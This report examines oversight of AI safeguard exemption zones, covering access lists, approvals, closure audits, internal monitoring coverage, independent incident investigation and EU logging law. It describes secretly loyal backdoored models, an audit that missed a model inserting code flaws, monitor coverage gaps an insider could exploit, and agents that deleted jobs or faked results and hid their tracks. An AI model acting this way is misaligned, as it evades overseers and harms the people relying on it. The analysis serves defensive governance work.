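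The practical case for building in access is strongest when an investigator has good evidence that one customer is designing a weapon. The investigator then needs to read that customer's work, and 300 random samples from the whole data centre won't help. Usage figures can't show whether the work is dangerous either, because a dangerous model and a harmless one may need the same amount of computing. Lu acknowledges that compute monitoring becomes less useful as regulators receive less information.

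However, outsiders could steal a means of access to every customer's data, and insiders could misuse it. Determined offenders could encrypt their own data or split the work into smaller jobs that attract less attention. Lu expects a general backdoor to fail in court for similar reasons, since it would expose many customers to reach a few.

Attestation makes a backdoor harder to justify. If the backdoor's code is in the open software that the hardware measures, every customer can find it, and the most suspicious customers will leave. If the government hides the code by making the manufacturer sign false measurements, nobody can rely on the manufacturer's signature anymore, including inspectors who use it to check what other companies are running.

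An order to the customer is usually better because the customer holds the keys and can open the relevant records without exposing anyone else's. Lu recommends limiting routine reports to objective usage figures and using technology that confirms compliance without revealing the underlying data. Courts would still have to decide whether the government conducts a search when it compels software to read everything and report only yes or no. A guilty customer may destroy its records or keys when the order arrives. Investigators couldn't then recover the contents, but if the customer had already cryptographically committed to the records, they would know which ones it had failed to produce.

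## Approving, limiting and closing a zone

The people who run a zone decide what it records, who may enter and when it ends, and one of them may be misusing it. The zone's designers have to guard against them as well as the AI.

### Short access lists

Developers protect a model's weights by giving very few people access to them. In 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. A security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists further controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights.

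Security is a strong reason to keep the list short, because a thief can steal any account on it and a rival can bribe any person on it. If each account has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one compromise is 63% with 200 accounts and about 10% with 20. A company can't recall stolen weights, and the thief can run the model without any safeguards.

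But a shorter list means fewer people might notice a colleague's misuse. If each person with access has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 98% with 200 people and 33% with 20. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume people act independently, while colleagues attend the same meetings and defer to the same manager.

An organisation can avoid much of this conflict by keeping separate lists of who can access the weights, which might be twenty people, and who can read the usage log, which might be a hundred. The log shows who ran which model, for how long and with which safeguards off, and people can read it without access to the weights. Some of the readers should be researchers from other teams, because an accountant can't tell whether a large job called "test 7" is a test.

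### What a few insiders could do

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* why unmonitored insiders may be more dangerous at an AI company than elsewhere. Seizing power illegally has always required many helpers, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan. If AI systems can do the helpers' work, a handful of people may be enough.

The authors worry that leaders with exclusive access to a model that is better than anyone else at hacking or strategy could divert the company's computing power to run many copies of it, and remove the safeguards that would make it refuse. They could also train it to be secretly loyal to them, so that it behaves normally in tests and serves them when it gets the chance. If that model helps build its successors, it could pass its loyalty on to them.

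The argument is about systems considerably more capable than today's. The plot would also leave traces, because diverted chips appear in bills and power use, and somebody has to put the loyalty into the training data. It is less certain that an audit would find the loyalty afterwards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes four exercises in which the company tried its auditing methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. The audits succeeded in the first three but failed in the latest, where the model put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. A zone without that monitoring would have lost the one safeguard that worked, and a malicious insider could have trained the model to hide the behaviour better.

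Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. In April, however, the company acknowledged that it couldn't definitively rule out intentional corruption of training data. Its April threat model also left out intentional misuse by people, so an agent that faithfully carried out a dishonest employee's orders would fall outside the assessment's main focus. The August report also excludes sophisticated insiders from the scope of the company's security standard for weights. Anthropic defends this exclusion by saying that no frontier developer meets the bar of protecting weights against such insiders.

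Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties and security that holds even against senior executives. They also want several independent groups to have access to the strongest capabilities. This is mostly compatible with a short access list if the groups use the model through a monitored interface and never handle the weights.

### The written approval

A written approval makes it possible to tell later whether a zone has stayed within its limits. Suppose that a developer wants to measure how well a new model can break into a simulated hospital network. It plans 400 runs over two weeks on 30 machines, and each run occupies one machine for 20 hours. The approval might look like this:

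| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure the new model's hacking ability on the simulated hospital network, in 400 runs |
| Owner | The head of the cyber testing team, with a named deputy for nights and weekends |
| Excluded monitor | The misuse classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, and nothing else |
| What still watches | A live scope monitor, a network log at the boundary and stored transcripts |
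| Expected traffic | Connections to the model's interface only, about 50 MB per run |
| People inside | Five named testers, whose credentials expire with the zone |
| Time limit | 14 days, after which the classifiers switch back on automatically |
| Stop conditions | Any connection to another address, any action outside the test's scope, or a gap of more than ten minutes in the log |
| Records | A store that the security team runs; testers can add entries but can't change or delete them |
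| Approver | A safety manager from another department, who won't use the zone or its results |

The entry for the excluded monitor has to be exact, because a single switch may turn off more than intended. When Anthropic left its biological-weapons classifiers off for contractors, the same setting also stopped the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people, vetted only by their own employers, exchanged some 133 million messages with the models while the classifiers were off. Anthropic could later run a classifier over the transcripts only because the setting hadn't stopped those from being kept too. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts that didn't come from authorised attack testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

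An automatic time limit would have exposed the problem much earlier. If the contractors' traffic was steady, a two-week exemption would have covered about 5.6 million exchanges before someone had to request another.

The approver should lose nothing by refusing. A colleague who needs the test results for a product launch is a poor choice, and so is anyone who reports to the owner. If the owner is the chief executive, nobody on the staff is really independent, and a board member or an outside assessor should sign. Requiring an independent approver slows approval, which matters to a defender responding to an attack. An organisation could let a zone run for 24 hours on one signature and require the full approval for anything longer.

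Records need protection from the people whose work they describe. The Future of Life Institute noted in a 2025 survey of developers' plans that OpenAI's safety framework suggests logging all agent actions in a database that nobody can edit. Somebody still administers the database, so the security team should send a daily cryptographic fingerprint of it to a person outside both teams. The security team should also add a harmless test entry every few minutes. If these entries stop arriving, staff will know the log has failed before they need it.

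### Closing the zone

On day 12 of the imaginary test, the owner asks for four more days because 38 runs have crashed and need repeating. The approver calculates that 438 runs, including the repeats, need 8,760 machine-hours, and that 30 machines provide 10,080 hours in two weeks. The repeats fit, so the approver refuses the extension.

When the zone closes, someone who took no part in the tests compares figures from three separate systems:

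| Source | Expected for 438 runs | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent across the boundary | 21.9 GB | 23.1 GB |
| Machine time | 8,760 hours | 9,240 hours |
| Stored transcripts | 438 | 438 |

The 438 transcripts look complete, but the traffic and the machine time both correspond to 462 runs. Random variation is unlikely to explain the 1.2 GB of excess traffic, because if runs typically vary by 15 MB, the total for 438 runs should vary by only about 0.3 GB. The reviewer asks the testers, and one of them admits to trying a second model on spare machines, with the transcripts going to a private folder. The tester may have meant no harm, but for 24 runs a different model worked without misuse classifiers, and nobody had approved it or could review it.

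This comparison would also reveal the theft of a large model's weights, which take up hundreds of gigabytes. It wouldn't reveal the theft of a 100 MB file, so the stop conditions also restrict the addresses the zone can contact.

The owner then removes the testers' credentials, copies of the weights and firewall exceptions that the zone needed. The next day, a reviewer should try the old credentials to confirm that they fail, and send a harmless test prompt to check that the classifiers fire again. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a platform to get an access key, and could access Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so most of the delay was in discovering it.

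Whoever closes a zone should search the configuration files and notes that agents read for old instructions, which can be as dangerous as old keys. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging this employee's use of AI, and the automated monitoring didn't cover it. Instructions left over from earlier work led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

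### Signs that a zone is going wrong

A zone can drift a long way from its approval without anyone deciding that it should. Several signs are visible from outside:

- The deadline keeps moving. If an approver grants 98% of requests without much thought, a two-week zone that ought to close has a 77% chance of surviving 13 renewals and lasting another six months. A second renewal should need a new approver.
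- The work has outgrown its purpose. New people, models or data arrive under the old approval, each a small addition. The approver should ask whether the whole would pass as a new request.
- Records are missing or late. A gap is most suspicious when the machines were busy at the time, or when the gaps follow one person's shifts.
- The approver has started to use the zone, or has come to depend on its results.
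- Nothing ever goes wrong. Machines crash and monitors raise false alarms in any busy test range, so a spotless log may mean that people have stopped writing in it.

All of these can have innocent explanations, and if a reviewer treats each one as proof of misconduct, people will soon report fewer of them. They are good reasons to check the records and, if the records are incomplete, to close the zone until someone can explain the gaps.

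### How much internal AI use developers monitor

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that any of seven leading developers had safeguards to control misaligned models inside the company, though some may have had them without saying so. Anthropic's 2026 reports are much more specific, and readers can use them to roughly estimate what the company would notice.

Anthropic's main system reviews internal use after the fact. Some of its monitors read only the model's answers, including its reasoning, while others also read the prompts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the share of each kind of traffic they cover. The last column below shows the chance that a monitor reads at least one of 100 exchanges that are part of the same misuse, assuming the sampling is random.

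| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answers from the most common agent software | Answers | All | 100% |
| Other reasoned answers with signs of tool use | Answers | 5% | 99% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompts and answers | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Other direct requests to the models, with signs of tool use | Prompts and answers | 0.2% | 18% |
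| All other traffic | Prompts and answers | 0.02%, not consistently | 2% |

Coverage is good where most employees work and poor elsewhere. An insider who knew this could write a small program to call the model directly and stay in the fourth row. The shares match those Anthropic gave in April, although a newer Claude model now does some of the reading.

Reading a transcript doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. A second stage discards about 95% of what the prompt-reading monitors flag, and researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. When Anthropic added five transcripts from a practice attack to a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four of them. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview mass-deleted computing jobs by mistake. The monitors flagged the exchanges, but the second stage didn't forward them. Anthropic thinks this is because that stage concentrates on the most dangerous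 kinds of behaviour.

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors and found one strategy that they almost never caught. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were some simple ways to disable monitoring. It judged that its models were unlikely to exploit these weaknesses without being told about them, and left the details out of the public report to keep them out of training data. This is a sensible precaution against models, but Anthropic made the withheld text available to its technical employees generally, so a dishonest employee could have read it. Sharing the details internally also gives honest employees a chance to fix the weaknesses, and Anthropic has repaired some of those METR found. A designer who fears insiders more than models might reasonably show those details only to the monitoring team and an outside assessor.

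At the end of August, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. It was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls would probably have stopped the agents that deleted the jobs. They will stop an employee who deliberately runs agents with weaker safeguards only if employees can't switch the controls off, which the announcement doesn't address.

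IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic, in its October 26 filing for a stock market listing, admits that its monitoring still doesn't reach every internal and external deployment. It is also unclear what obliges Anthropic to close the gaps. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployments.

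### Independent investigation of incidents

In April, Anthropic's practice was for staff to report strange model behaviour on the company's internal Slack and decide case by case how much effort to put into investigating it. This is quick, but the people who decide may have approved the work that went wrong.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed in 2026 that developers log every incident in which an agent clearly acts against its users' or developers' intentions. Independent researchers would lead the investigation of the most serious incidents, or at least review it in depth. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across the industry in May, including faked results and attempts by agents to cover their tracks.

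Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with it.

To do this, METR says, investigators need complete transcripts and the ability to run every model involved, so that they can try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should be able to interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they could also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Granting this much access increases the number of people with access, which security teams want to reduce. METR also concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting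 with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

The Anthropic incidents support the case for outside reviewers, since the fourth came to light during preparations for METR's review. A follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered which period, models and kinds of test its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. An investigator should ask for this information first, because even a thorough search can give false confidence if the set of records is incomplete.

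Reviews of a company's own reports are less demanding but also less informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed Anthropic's February report, and also drew on a nonpublic document from the company containing an internal review and some monitoring results. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's August report for their October review. They could judge whether the company's reasoning was coherent, but couldn't check whether the monitoring covered what Anthropic claimed. Anthropic checked their review and redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions during that process.

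Somebody also has to start a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its mission, can request an outside review of the risk reports. thezvi noted in August that the Trust hadn't requested one, and recommended that it do so next time.

### Logging and human oversight under EU law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes some of these records compulsory, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or sort emergency patients by urgency. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise.

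The Act also requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed their start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

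A hospital that plans to use AI in encrypted memory to sort emergency patients has time to prepare, but encryption doesn't exempt it from keeping logs. The Act requires a record of events that help identify risks, not a full copy of every conversation. It doesn't require the cloud company to hold that record, so the hospital could probably comply by keeping the logs itself, encrypted with its own key.

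The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. The logging rules therefore probably wouldn't apply to the two-week test on a simulated hospital network. The pre-market exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer couldn't rely on it to test the same system on a working hospital's patients. A test with an accidental internet connection is harder to classify, because its designers believed it was a simulation.
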